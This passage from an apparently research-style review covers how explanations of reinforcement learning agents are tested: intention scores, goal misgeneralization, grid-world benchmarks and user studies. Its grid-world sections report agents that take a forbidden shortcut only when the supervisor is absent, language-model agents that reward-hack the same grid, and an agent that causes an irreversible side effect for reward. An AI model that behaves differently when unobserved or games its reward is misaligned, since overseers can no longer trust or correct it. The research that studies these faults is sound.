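|---|---|---|
| PPO agent in a divided kitchen | 77% | 91% |
| Agents that deliver soup in a cramped kitchen | about 15% | very high |
| Agent that acts at random | under 0.1% | high |

The random agent shows why reliability is not enough on its own. In a few states, even random moves will probably fulfil a desire.

An agent with low interpretability may still have a goal. In the divided kitchen, one cook can't reach the pots or the serving counter, so none of the three desires could apply to it. It might still be trying to pass onions to its partner, but nobody had included that desire.

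The measures can expose problems that a team's score does not show. In another kitchen, one pair averaged 102, but one of the agents was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires, and its partner did all the work. In a recorded game from the divided kitchen, another agent had no attributed intention between about steps 200 and 280, when it was waiting for a dish while its partner kept passing onions. Later it stood by the serving counter with soup but kept turning towards an onion. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never before seen an onion there while it held soup.

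Reliability is also calculated from the graph's own probabilities, not from new episodes, so it can be high even when the graph describes the agent badly. One agent's surrogate scored 0 without the partner's location, yet adding the location made little difference to either measure. The 77% and 91% in the table are more credible because the surrogate for the agent they describe lost only about 5% of the original score.

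### Choice or opportunity

An agent's intention to fulfill a desire can be low because the agent avoids fulfilling it or because it has no opportunity to do so. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a short outline of a doctoral project, proposes to distinguish these cases by calculating a *potential intention*, the highest intention the agent could have if it were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire.

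Suppose, in the earlier example with an intention of 0.69, that nothing the agent does at A or B could improve on 0.9 and 0.2. If A and B result from different actions, the potential intention is 0.9, and the agent falls short because it sometimes chooses the action that leads to B. If they are random results of the same action, the potential intention is 0.69 and the agent cannot do better.

The exploring agent in the 3×3 grid has a potential intention of 1 to enter the pit, so its actual intention of 0.053 reflects its choices. But the program can calculate potential intention only from moves in the log. A log of greedy episodes contains no move into the pit, so the graph would give a potential intention of 0 and the pit would look unreachable.

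Montese also wants to explain how an agent sets priorities. The outline's example is a self-driving car that intends to change lanes and stay safe, then brakes when another car cuts in. The existing method can show that the car braked with the intention of avoiding a collision, but not that it prioritized safety over the lane change. This is work in progress, and Montese gives no results for either idea.

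### Does a probability amount to an intention?

One could object that calling I_d(s) an intention reads a purpose into statistics. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that attributing intent to opaque agents can be dangerous, that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and that the attribution may be formally wrong. They reply that people attribute intentions to agents anyway, often after watching only a few episodes. It is better to make people state the guess precisely, then measure how often it comes true and judge whether it is useful and reliable.

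That is a good defence of the score as a forecast, but it doesn't justify the word "intention", because a forecast can't separate what an agent is aiming for from what happens along the way. The greedy agent in the 3×3 grid has an intention of 1 both to enter the goal, which earns a reward, and to enter the top-right corner, which doesn't. An observer who proposed the corner as the agent's aim would get perfect scores at the start, and nothing in the graph would reveal the mistake.

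### Many rewards fit one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would account for an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell point out that there are always many such functions. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

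Other changes are less obvious. Give each state s any number Φ(s), with 0 for states that end the episode, and add

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same. For example, let Φ be 1 at the top-right corner of the 3×3 grid and 0 elsewhere. The agent now earns 0.9 for entering the corner and loses 1 for leaving it. On the top route, the gain comes on the second move and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after discounting. The loss comes on the third move and is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. They cancel, so both routes still have a return of 0.729. No amount of watching an optimal agent in this grid would reveal whether it had trained with the bonus.

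These two reward functions would produce the same optimal behaviour in every situation. The ambiguity is more serious when two goals agree only in the observed situations. Suppose the agent's table included the goal's position as well as the row and column, so that the agent could respond if the goal moved. In training, the goal was always at (3,3), the bottom-right corner. The agent may have learned to go to the goal or to go to that corner, and both give the same trajectories in training. A policy graph would give both desires an intention of 1.

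Moving the goal can reveal the difference, but the starting position matters. If we move the goal to (3,1) and start the agent at (1,1), an agent that seeks the goal moves down twice. An agent that seeks the corner might take the left route and reach the goal by accident. Starting at (3,2) is better, because an agent that seeks the goal moves left and one that seeks the corner moves right. Even then, a move to the right doesn't prove that the agent seeks the corner, because it could be repeating the moves it learned in training.

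### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues carried out this kind of test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained PPO agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a randomly generated maze. When they placed the cheese at random, the agents could still find their way through unfamiliar mazes but tended to go to the corner, often ignoring the cheese. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Varying the cheese's position more widely in training made the failure less common.

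In another maze, the agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. When they then had to choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape, they generally chose the one of the same colour. Nothing in the training episodes favoured either colour or shape, so an observer could not have predicted this choice from them alone.

A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), tests a way to train agents that avoid the problem. It compares training on randomly chosen grid worlds with training on grid worlds chosen for high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the goal is elsewhere, so the second method trains it on more of the worlds that distinguish reaching the goal from reaching the corner. Agents trained this way were less prone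 to goal misgeneralization, though not immune.

### Measuring a behaviour without naming a goal

If an agent's behaviour is consistent with more than one goal, a researcher can ask about the behaviour itself, using the behaviour measure m that Rachum and colleagues propose. In the 3×3 grid, such a measure can distinguish between the two possible goals.

With the goal moved to (3,1) and the agent at (3,2), let

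m = probability of moving left − probability of moving right.

An agent that seeks the goal scores 1, and one that seeks the corner scores −1. If the agent is deterministic, one query is enough to determine the score. A fuller measure would average the score over many goal positions, since a habit should show up in more than one state.

An intention depends on the environment as well as the policy, but the measures Rachum and colleagues recommend depend only on the agent's action probabilities in a fixed set of states. Tailgating, for example, is measured as the average probability of not slowing down when the car ahead is close, whether or not a crash follows, and calculating it takes no rollouts. If the policy is a network, a researcher with access to its weights can also calculate how changing them would raise or lower the measure. One of the methods the paper discusses could then search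 for the smallest policy change that reduces a dangerous habit to a chosen level.

In one example, Rachum and colleagues trained a PPO agent to drive on a simulated motorway. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, then learned to speed up, which caused more crashes but earned more reward overall. They used six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into another car to define a collision measure, which they tracked through training.

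The chosen situations can be too specific. If overtaking is measured only at the moment when the next car is 20 metres ahead, an agent that waits until 10 metres to overtake would get a low score. Overtaking also takes several actions, so a measure based on the first lane change would miss the rest.

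## What grid worlds can and cannot test

We tested whether an agent seeks the goal or the corner by moving the goal in the 3×3 grid and querying the agent once. Tests like this are easy in a grid world and hard almost anywhere else, so researchers often try a new explanation method in a grid world first. A method that works there may still fail on an agent that controls a robot.

### Checks that need a small world

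A grid world can be small enough for a tester to compare an explanation with the agent's action in every state. The tester can also calculate the optimal Q-values, which are unknown for most Atari games, by repeatedly setting every table entry to its target until nothing changes. These values help to distinguish a bad explanation from a bad agent. Suppose a method explains that the agent turned back at (1,2) because going ahead was worth less. The optimal values are 0.81 for going ahead and 0.656 for turning back, so either the agent has learned a wrong value or the explanation is wrong. The tester can find out which by checking the agent's own table.

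Because the tester can put hazards anywhere, the tester controls the reason for a move. For example, an agent might break the tie at the start by moving down and then follow the left route. If we close the top route with a second pit at (1,2) and train another agent, it will also go down, down, right, right. The two logs are identical, but the first agent moved down because of a tie-breaking rule and the second because of the new pit. A method that gives the same explanation for both moves has missed the reason for at least one of them.

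Explanations of an agent's behavior in a grid world are easy to score because the tester checks for a named feature, such as "pit to the right", rather than a patch of pixels. People with no training can also read the map, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues could ask 81 people to predict an agent's moves.

Retraining also takes little computation. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN on small artificial tasks in 35 seconds on average, on one laptop core. A DQN for an Atari game took them four days of processor time and 64 GB of memory. Methods that train a new agent for every question are therefore practical mainly on small tasks.

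### The common tasks

| Task | Size | What it is good for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 500 states, 6 actions | Whether an explanation names the right factor |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 map | 16 states, 4 actions | Random effects of actions |
| MiniGrid | Varies with the layout; 7 actions | Partial views and new layouts |
| Key-and-door rooms | 16,944 reachable states in Garrido-Merchán's first task | Steps that must come in order |
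| AI Safety Gridworlds | At most 10×10 cells, 4 actions | Gaps between the reward and what the designer wanted |

The *Taxi* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of tasks, lists 500 states, which combine 25 positions for the taxi, 5 places for the passenger (four landmarks and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step, 20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off. The destination shouldn't matter before the pickup, so if a method gives it as the reason for a move made then, the tester can change the destination and see whether the agent's move changes.

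Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* adds randomness. Its 4×4 map has a hole at (2,2), where the 3×3 grid has its pit. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction or either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. At (2,1), left is the only action that cannot end in the hole, because the agent either slides up or down or bumps into the edge and stays put. A well-trained agent will therefore seem to push against the edge for no reason, and a correct explanation has to mention the slipping. It should not mention a penalty, because falling into the hole gives a reward of 0 and the agent loses only its chance of earning 1 at the goal.

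*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents MiniGrid as a deliberately minimal library that lets researchers build new tasks quickly. In the basic version, which *Improving generalization in reinforcement learning through forked agents* (2022) uses, the agent sees only a 7×7 area, with three numbers for each cell. This allows a simple check on explanations of the agent's moves. If the agent has no memory, an object outside its view cannot be the reason for a move, even if that reason would be sensible.

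However, studies that use MiniGrid differ in what the agent can see and do. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021), the agent receives the whole map. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the agents have only three of the seven actions because their tasks involve only navigation.

MiniGrid's objects include lava, balls, boxes, doors and keys, and a key opens a door of the same colour, as *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) describes. In a key-and-door room, the agent may walk away from the goal because it needs the key first. A tester can add a second key of the wrong colour to see whether an explanation distinguishes it from the key the agent needs.

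*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents grids for eight safety problems. Besides the reward, each grid has a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designer wanted. In the side-effects grid, a box stands in the agent's way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns for two policies. Pushing the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, gives a return of 45, while a detour that pushes it sideways gives 43. The performance function subtracts 10 for the corner, so the hidden scores are 35 and 43. The tester therefore knows that a trained agent would push the box into the corner because this saves two steps and the reward does not depend on the box.

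Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, one of them a version of Rainbow. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score when it differed from that reward. The suite leaves out interpretability, which proved harder to specify as a grid world. Researchers can use it to train agents with known faults, but it has no score for explanations of those faults.

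### Planting a flaw

In their survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) call for benchmarks that compare explanations with a known truth where possible. One way to do this is to plant a flaw in the agent and see whether the explanation reveals it.

Suppose we wrap the agent from the 3×3 grid in a short program that changes only its move at (2,1), where it now goes right, into the pit. A black-box method has no access to the wrapper. From the usual start the agent still takes the top route, so neither a log of greedy episodes nor a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips from them shows the flaw. STACHE would reveal it, because the region around (1,2) grows from two cells to five and now includes (2,1).

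The column rule also matches the flawed agent in all seven cells. But a tree fitted to greedy logs produces the same rule for the sound agent, so the tree would pass a test on the flawed agent alone by luck. The tester therefore needs to explain both agents and check that the explanations differ in the right place.

A flaw planted through training is harder to control. If we gave the agent a reward of 1 for entering the pit from (2,1), the value would spread back to the start, where moving down would be worth 0.9 and moving right only 0.729. The agent would then walk into the pit in every episode, so the flaw would be obvious without an explanation method.

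Some flaws appear only under a particular condition. In Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor grid, the agent can take a short cut across a tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking the short cut only in those. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present, so an agent that maximises its reward will take the short cut only when the supervisor is absent. This behaviour would never appear in a log of supervised episodes.

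In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language-model agents in this grid had an average reward of 25.8 and an average hidden score of 12.3. Under the original scoring, that gap corresponds to about 45 unpunished crossings per 100 episodes, or nearly one for every unsupervised episode. The gap ranged from 7.5 to 21 across five random seeds, so a tester who ran only one seed could have judged the flaw mild or severe.

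A seed fixes the chance events in a run, and in the 3×3 grid it may determine which way the agent breaks the tie. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds but dropped the worst quarter of the runs because one of the two algorithms was unstable. In a test of explanations, I would be inclined to keep those runs, because people most need explanations of agents that fail.

 The explanation method may also depend on chance, for example when it clusters trajectories, and then it needs several seeds of its own.

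Copies of the agent saved during training provide more test cases without extra training. If a method explains an untrained agent and a trained one in the same way, it is not describing anything the agent learned. Elashkin and Grumberg compared three stages of training in Taxi for this purpose.

Explanations can also be tested on new layouts. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for agents, which is to train on a fixed set of levels and test on unseen ones. For an explanation, the tester fits a surrogate on some layouts and checks its predictions of the agent's moves on others. Even a small change in layout can expose a false explanation. In Leike and colleagues' lava grid, the bridge across the lava shifts by one cell after training. "It avoids lava" may fit every training episode of an agent that has only memorised where to walk, but testing with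 the shifted bridge shows that it is false.

At the speeds Rajan and colleagues measured, training 20 agents for such a test would take about 12 minutes on their small tasks and 80 days of processor time on Atari.

### The case for grid worlds and its limits

In their paper on GriddlyJS, a browser-based tool for building grid worlds, Bamford and colleagues argue that the discrete states and actions of grid worlds let agents train with much less computation while keeping the central problems of reinforcement learning, such as exploration, planning and generalisation. They point out that grid worlds can include chess, Go and NetHack, a dungeon game that hand-written bots still played better than deep reinforcement learning agents in 2022. They concede that a grid cannot directly represent continuous states, which many robotics tasks need.

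This is a good argument for training agents in grid worlds, but it only partly applies to testing explanations. Explanations are easier to check when all the states can be listed and the optimal values calculated, which nobody can do for hard grid worlds such as NetHack. In small grid worlds, the agent may not need an explanation method. Seven arrows on a map completely describe the greedy agent in the 3×3 grid, and 20 maps with 25 moves each would cover Taxi. A new method ought to give people information that those maps don't.

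Small grids also contain few distractions, because the designer has usually left out whatever doesn't matter. Rajan and colleagues' tasks can include *irrelevant features*, which change by their own rules and never affect the reward. Suppose a lamp in the 3×3 grid switches on and off at random. An explanation that mentions the lamp can be correct even though the optimal moves stay the same. If training stops before the values settle, the agent may rate moving right slightly above moving down when the lamp is on, and the reverse when it is off, so that the lamp decides its first move. Fourteen queries, one for each cell and lamp setting, would show whether this has happened.

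Some findings about agents carry over to larger tasks. Rajan and colleagues noticed that Rainbow did badly on one of their small tasks, traced this to a broken component in a software library, and saw the same fault in more complex environments. They warn that small tasks support only broad conclusions and may miss finer differences between agents. Leike and colleagues treat their grids as a minimal check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a harder setting. It seems reasonable to treat explanation methods the same way, taking a failure in a grid world more seriously than a success.

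*Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) tests one method on tasks of different sizes. The method searches for short programs, such as "if there is a wall at this position, turn left, otherwise go forward", that reproduce a sequence of an agent's moves. The maze agent sees 5×5 cells, and the agents in miniature versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders see 10×10.

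The programs could imitate at most about 50 consecutive moves, while whole episodes can last 1,000. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that an explanation may be wrong if its program covers only part of a trajectory. In Space Invaders, the version that combined a language model with a growing library of functions wrote programs more complicated than the moves required. The researchers also had to supply the basic functions, such as looking up the object in a given cell. This is straightforward on a grid but much harder with images or continuous states, and they left those cases for later work.

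Garrido-Merchán's more recent tests do include continuous states, and there the extracted rules fell behind ordinary trees.

### Repeating one study in five tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer more direct evidence about what carries over from grid worlds. They repeated Deshmukh and colleagues' study of trajectory attribution, which explains an agent's action by identifying the group of training episodes whose removal changes that action. They used the three original tasks (a 7×7 grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah) and added the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert. The table gives their verdict on four claims.

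| Claim | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a cluster lowers the estimated return from the start | Held | Held | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Clusters contain recognisable behaviours | Held | Failed | Failed | Undecided | Undecided |
| Distant episodes influence decisions | Held | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| People can identify the episodes behind a decision | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

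In the grid world, the estimated return was 0.307 with all the data and between 0.287 and 0.305 with one cluster left out. Leaving out a cluster raised the estimate for seven of the ten clusters in HalfCheetah and two of the five in Q\*bert. These are the agents' own estimates, so a rise could mean either a better agent or one that overestimates its return more. In the grid world, a tester could tell these apart by calculating the true values.

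The claim about clusters held only in the grid world, where a program could check each trajectory for a simple sign, such as the −1 reward for falling into lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found clusters in which more than 90% of the trajectories shared one behaviour: falling into lava, reaching the goal in the top-right corner, or travelling to a goal from the middle of the grid. In Seaquest, they could clearly match a cluster to only one of the three original behaviours, refilling the oxygen tank. They could not interpret the clusters in HalfCheetah because its observations were too complex.

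When the method clustered the original 60 grid-world trajectories, all those in the same cluster had the same length, so it may have grouped them partly by length. This pattern disappeared with 250 trajectories, though the three behaviours remained.

To test the third claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how far each state was from the episodes that supposedly explained the agent's move there. In an 11×11 grid with four rooms, most average distances were above six steps. But when an episode does not pass through the state, their measure averages the distances to all of the episode's cells, which can make a nearby episode look distant. In the 3×3 grid, the top route starts one step from (2,1), yet its average distance from that cell is 2.6 if we include the goal and measure distances around the pit.

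The example from the 7×7 grid raises another doubt. The attributed episodes had given the original agent its preference for moving right at (1,1). Without them, all four moves were equally good, so the new agent's move depended on how it broke the tie.

To test the last claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed 20 people four trajectories at a time, two of which came from the attributed cluster. Participants picked one of those two about 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered both this sample and the original ten people too small to support the claim.

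The attributions were also unstable. Over five seeds, the most frequently chosen cluster in the grid world was chosen 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Reproducing the original example sometimes took more than one attempt because the clusters changed between runs.

The failures outside the grid world are difficult to interpret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the original code only for the grid world and wrote the rest themselves, without knowing all the settings. The original paper trained its agents "until saturation" without defining the term, and the reproduction could train its agents only briefly. Grid-world experiments took seconds on their laptops, while a run in Seaquest or HalfCheetah took between 50 minutes and 8 hours. HalfCheetah's actions are continuous, so two agents almost never choose exactly the same one, and the researchers had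 to decide how close two actions must be to count as equal. They concluded that the method is of questionable effect because it does not yet generalise to many environments. Their results support the claim about generalisation better than the claim about the method's effect, since poor training could account for some of the failures.

Rajapakse and colleagues later adapted the method as TREX and used it to find recognisable behaviours in a version of HalfCheetah. They used the agent's own network to turn each piece of trajectory into a vector, so TREX as they tested it needs more than black-box access. They did not test it in a grid world, where they could have compared its attributions with a known answer.

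## Whether explanations help people understand an agent

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the agent does or what its choices depend on. It is *useful* if it helps a person do something, such as predict the agent's next move or find a fault. An explanation can have either property without the other. A printout of all 28 Q-values from the 3×3 grid is faithful, but someone without the map may learn little from it. The column rule is wrong at (2,1), but a person who knows it can predict every move the agent makes from its usual start.

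### Automatic tests of faithfulness

The simplest automatic test counts how often an explanation predicts the agent's action. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) use this test in *CausalXRL* on their graphs of how a task's features influence one another and the agent's actions. The graphs predicted 88.7% of a LunarLander agent's actions, compared with 85.1% for a decision tree. In cart-pole, the tree did better, at 94.1% compared with 91.4% for the graphs.

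As with any measure of fidelity, the result depends on which states the test includes. It can also be high simply because the agent takes one action much more often than the others. In the Flappy Bird data collected for *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. A rule predicting that the agent never flaps would be right about 91% of the time but would miss every action that keeps the bird in the air.

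Researchers can test methods that mark certain steps of an episode as critical by making the agent act at random in those steps and measuring how far its return falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also describes the reverse test, in which the researcher disturbs the steps marked as unimportant and expects the return to change little. To compare two methods, the researcher disturbs the same number of steps for each.

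Here is the test on the top route of the 3×3 grid. In each row, one move is random and the agent follows its own policy afterwards.

| Cell with one random move | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), start | 0.693 | 0.036 |
| (1,2) | 0.269 | 0.460 |
| (1,3) | 0.658 | 0.071 |
| (2,3) | 0.312 | 0.417 |

A method passes the test if it marks (1,2) and (2,3) as critical. The test checks only which steps a method marks, so a method that marked the same two cells but gave a false reason for the agent's moves there would also pass. Like the HIGHLIGHTS score, the test ranks the start as the least important cell on the route.

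Researchers can also retrain the agent from the states each explanation method identifies as critical, then favor the method that leads to the largest improvement. But the score also depends on the retraining procedure. Cheng and colleagues note that restarting only from critical states can easily cause overfitting, so a good explanation could still score badly.

Xiong and colleagues test methods that rank the features of a state in two ways. They replace the important features with zeros and check whether the agent's action changes, or they add a little random noise to those features and measure the change in the network's output. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, but they can rank methods very differently. In cart-pole, Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, was the best of seven on the test with zeros and second-worst on the test with noise. TabularLIME was last with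 zeros and close to the best with noise.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise and acknowledge that such tests lack a solid theoretical basis. But using zeros has a similar problem, because a column value of 0 refers to a cell that doesn't exist in the 3×3 grid.

*Stability* tests measure how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly. Xiong and colleagues divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state and take the largest result among nearby states. A lower score means a more stable explanation. For a Pong agent, two closely related methods scored 0.04 and 5.49. A method that always gives the same explanation would get a perfect score of 0, even if that explanation were uninformative. A correct explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly. In the 3×3 grid, the pit is a reason not to move down at (1,2), but one cell to the right there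 is no pit below and the agent does move down.

### Does a more faithful explanation help?

Researchers who try to raise these scores usually assume that higher scores help people understand the agent better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption outside reinforcement learning, in a task where they could set the faithfulness exactly. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. The heat map was exactly right for one group and overlapped the correct stretch by 85%, 70% or 55% for the other three. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

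| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between the bottom two, so improving an explanation's faithfulness from 55% to 70% may not help the people who use it. Even with fully correct heat maps, many people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI used.

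### The "mere mortals" study

An earlier experiment with a reinforcement learning agent had found that extra information can help people describe the agent and still get in the way when they predict its moves. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack one of four objects at each decision. There were six types of reward, for example for damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one, and the agent learned a separate Q-value for each type c:

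Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

*Reward bars* showed these six values for each possible action. Saliency maps showed which properties of the objects affected the values. The 124 participants had no training in AI. Some saw the bars, some the maps, some both and some neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing its action and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

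People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all four groups, the bars had a significant effect, but the effect of the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. Its Q-values for many attacks on enemies included large penalties for harming allies. The agent had trained with SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, including its random attacks on allies. After training, the agent appeared to attack an ally only when it had no other option, so the penalties no longer made sense. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

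The prediction results were much less consistent. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right, so explanations could do little to improve accuracy. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, when the agent had simply attacked the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

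### Measuring what people can do

Anderson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of the agent, but many studies ask only for opinions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that opinions are not enough, because a high rating for satisfaction or understanding shows that people like an explanation but doesn't show that it works. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the researcher words the question. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure *actionability*, the ability of an explanation to change what people do.

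For people who debug agents, they propose several prediction tasks. The examples below use the 3×3 grid.

| What people predict | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Where does the agent go from (1,2)? | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about a long episode |
| The goal | Is it heading for the goal or the corner? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
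| The next sub-goal | Which cell is it trying to reach first? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| A change that alters the action | What would make it move down at (1,2)? | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation |

Such a test can't evaluate an explanation that already contains the answer. For teams of people and agents, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because people may do well without one.

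They would keep ratings because ratings indicate whether people would adopt an explanation. Researchers can also compare ratings with test results to check whether people know when they are wrong.

### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the second of these tasks with 100 people. They trained four DQNs on Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

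- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for each step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation:

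- a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training
- a chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence that named its next action
- a saliency map of what influenced that action

Guessing would give 25%. In the table, "confident" answers are those that participants marked as confident or very confident.

| Explanation | Correct | People with 3 or 4 right | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (out of 5) |
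|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 53.0% | 44 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 24% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than chance on every goal only with the clips. A goal becomes apparent over a series of moves, and a clip shows many moves. If Ms. Pacman runs straight at a dangerous ghost, for example, a viewer can probably rule out survival as the goal. People seem to reason like this without prompting. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learning a robot's policy often inferred the costs and rewards behind its behaviour.

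Clips worked less well when two goals led to similar play. People recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69% of the time. They recognised the agent that ate dots only about 41% of the time, and more often mistook it for the first agent.

A saliency map explains a single action but doesn't show its purpose. If the map highlights a ghost, the agent could be fleeing it, chasing it or trying to get caught. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the network relies on different parts of the screen than people expect, so even a sensible reading of the map leads to the wrong conclusion. Similarly, Huber and colleagues found that adding saliency maps to clips made no significant difference.

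The other two explanations each seemed to work for one goal. With charts of expected rewards, people identified the agent that tried to die in 50.5% of cases, but it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. With the sentence about the next action, people identified the agent that tried to survive in 46.5% of cases. But they chose survival more often than any other goal when they read these sentences, which raised their score for that agent.

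Participants were often overconfident. They were confident in 55% of their answers about the next action and 47% of their answers about saliency maps, though neither explanation helped them much. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the clips and the next-action sentences almost equally, but their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy but last on every rating.

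People's confidence was somewhat informative when the explanation was good. With clips, people were right in 31% of the answers they were unconfident about and 60% of those they were very confident about. With next-action sentences, they were right in only 21% of their very confident answers. Baer and colleagues similarly found that participants' ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. If this holds more widely, ratings are least reliable for bad explanations, which are the ones researchers most need to detect.

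The best method also needed the most access, because its clips came from the agent's training. Someone with only black-box access could use clips from new episodes instead, but the study didn't test those. It also didn't compare the training clips with ordinary footage of the agent, so the advantage may come just from watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the instructions confusing, that four questions per method is a small number, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

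### Finding out why an agent failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to find the cause of a failure. Their agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which learns from the same experience in reverse order and predicts the previous state. If someone expected a different action, the forward model predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model then generates an image of the earlier state in which the agent would have chosen that action.

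If the agent in the 3×3 grid got stuck at the wall added after training, an image of what it expected would show an open path where the wall is. Comparing that image with the real grid would reveal the wall.

The experiment used a two-dimensional world in which the agent made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained the agent in a fixed layout, where objects never moved or disappeared, so that it would fail when they changed something. In each of four scenarios, participants watched a video of a failure and saw four snapshots from it. They then chose which of four objects was affected and which of four things had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. One group of 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected, while the other 33 people saw no such images.

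| Change to the environment | With expected images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| **All scenarios** | **64.9%** | **26.5%** |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. People with the extra images were also more satisfied and found the task less demanding. They were not significantly faster, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68 for the other group.

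These effects are large, but the comparison group received no other kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show that generated images are better than, for example, a sentence about the missing object. Singh and colleagues hope people could use the images to correct the environment and get the agent working again, but they did not test this. People who saw the images also reported more trust in the system, which may not be a benefit when the agent has just failed four times.

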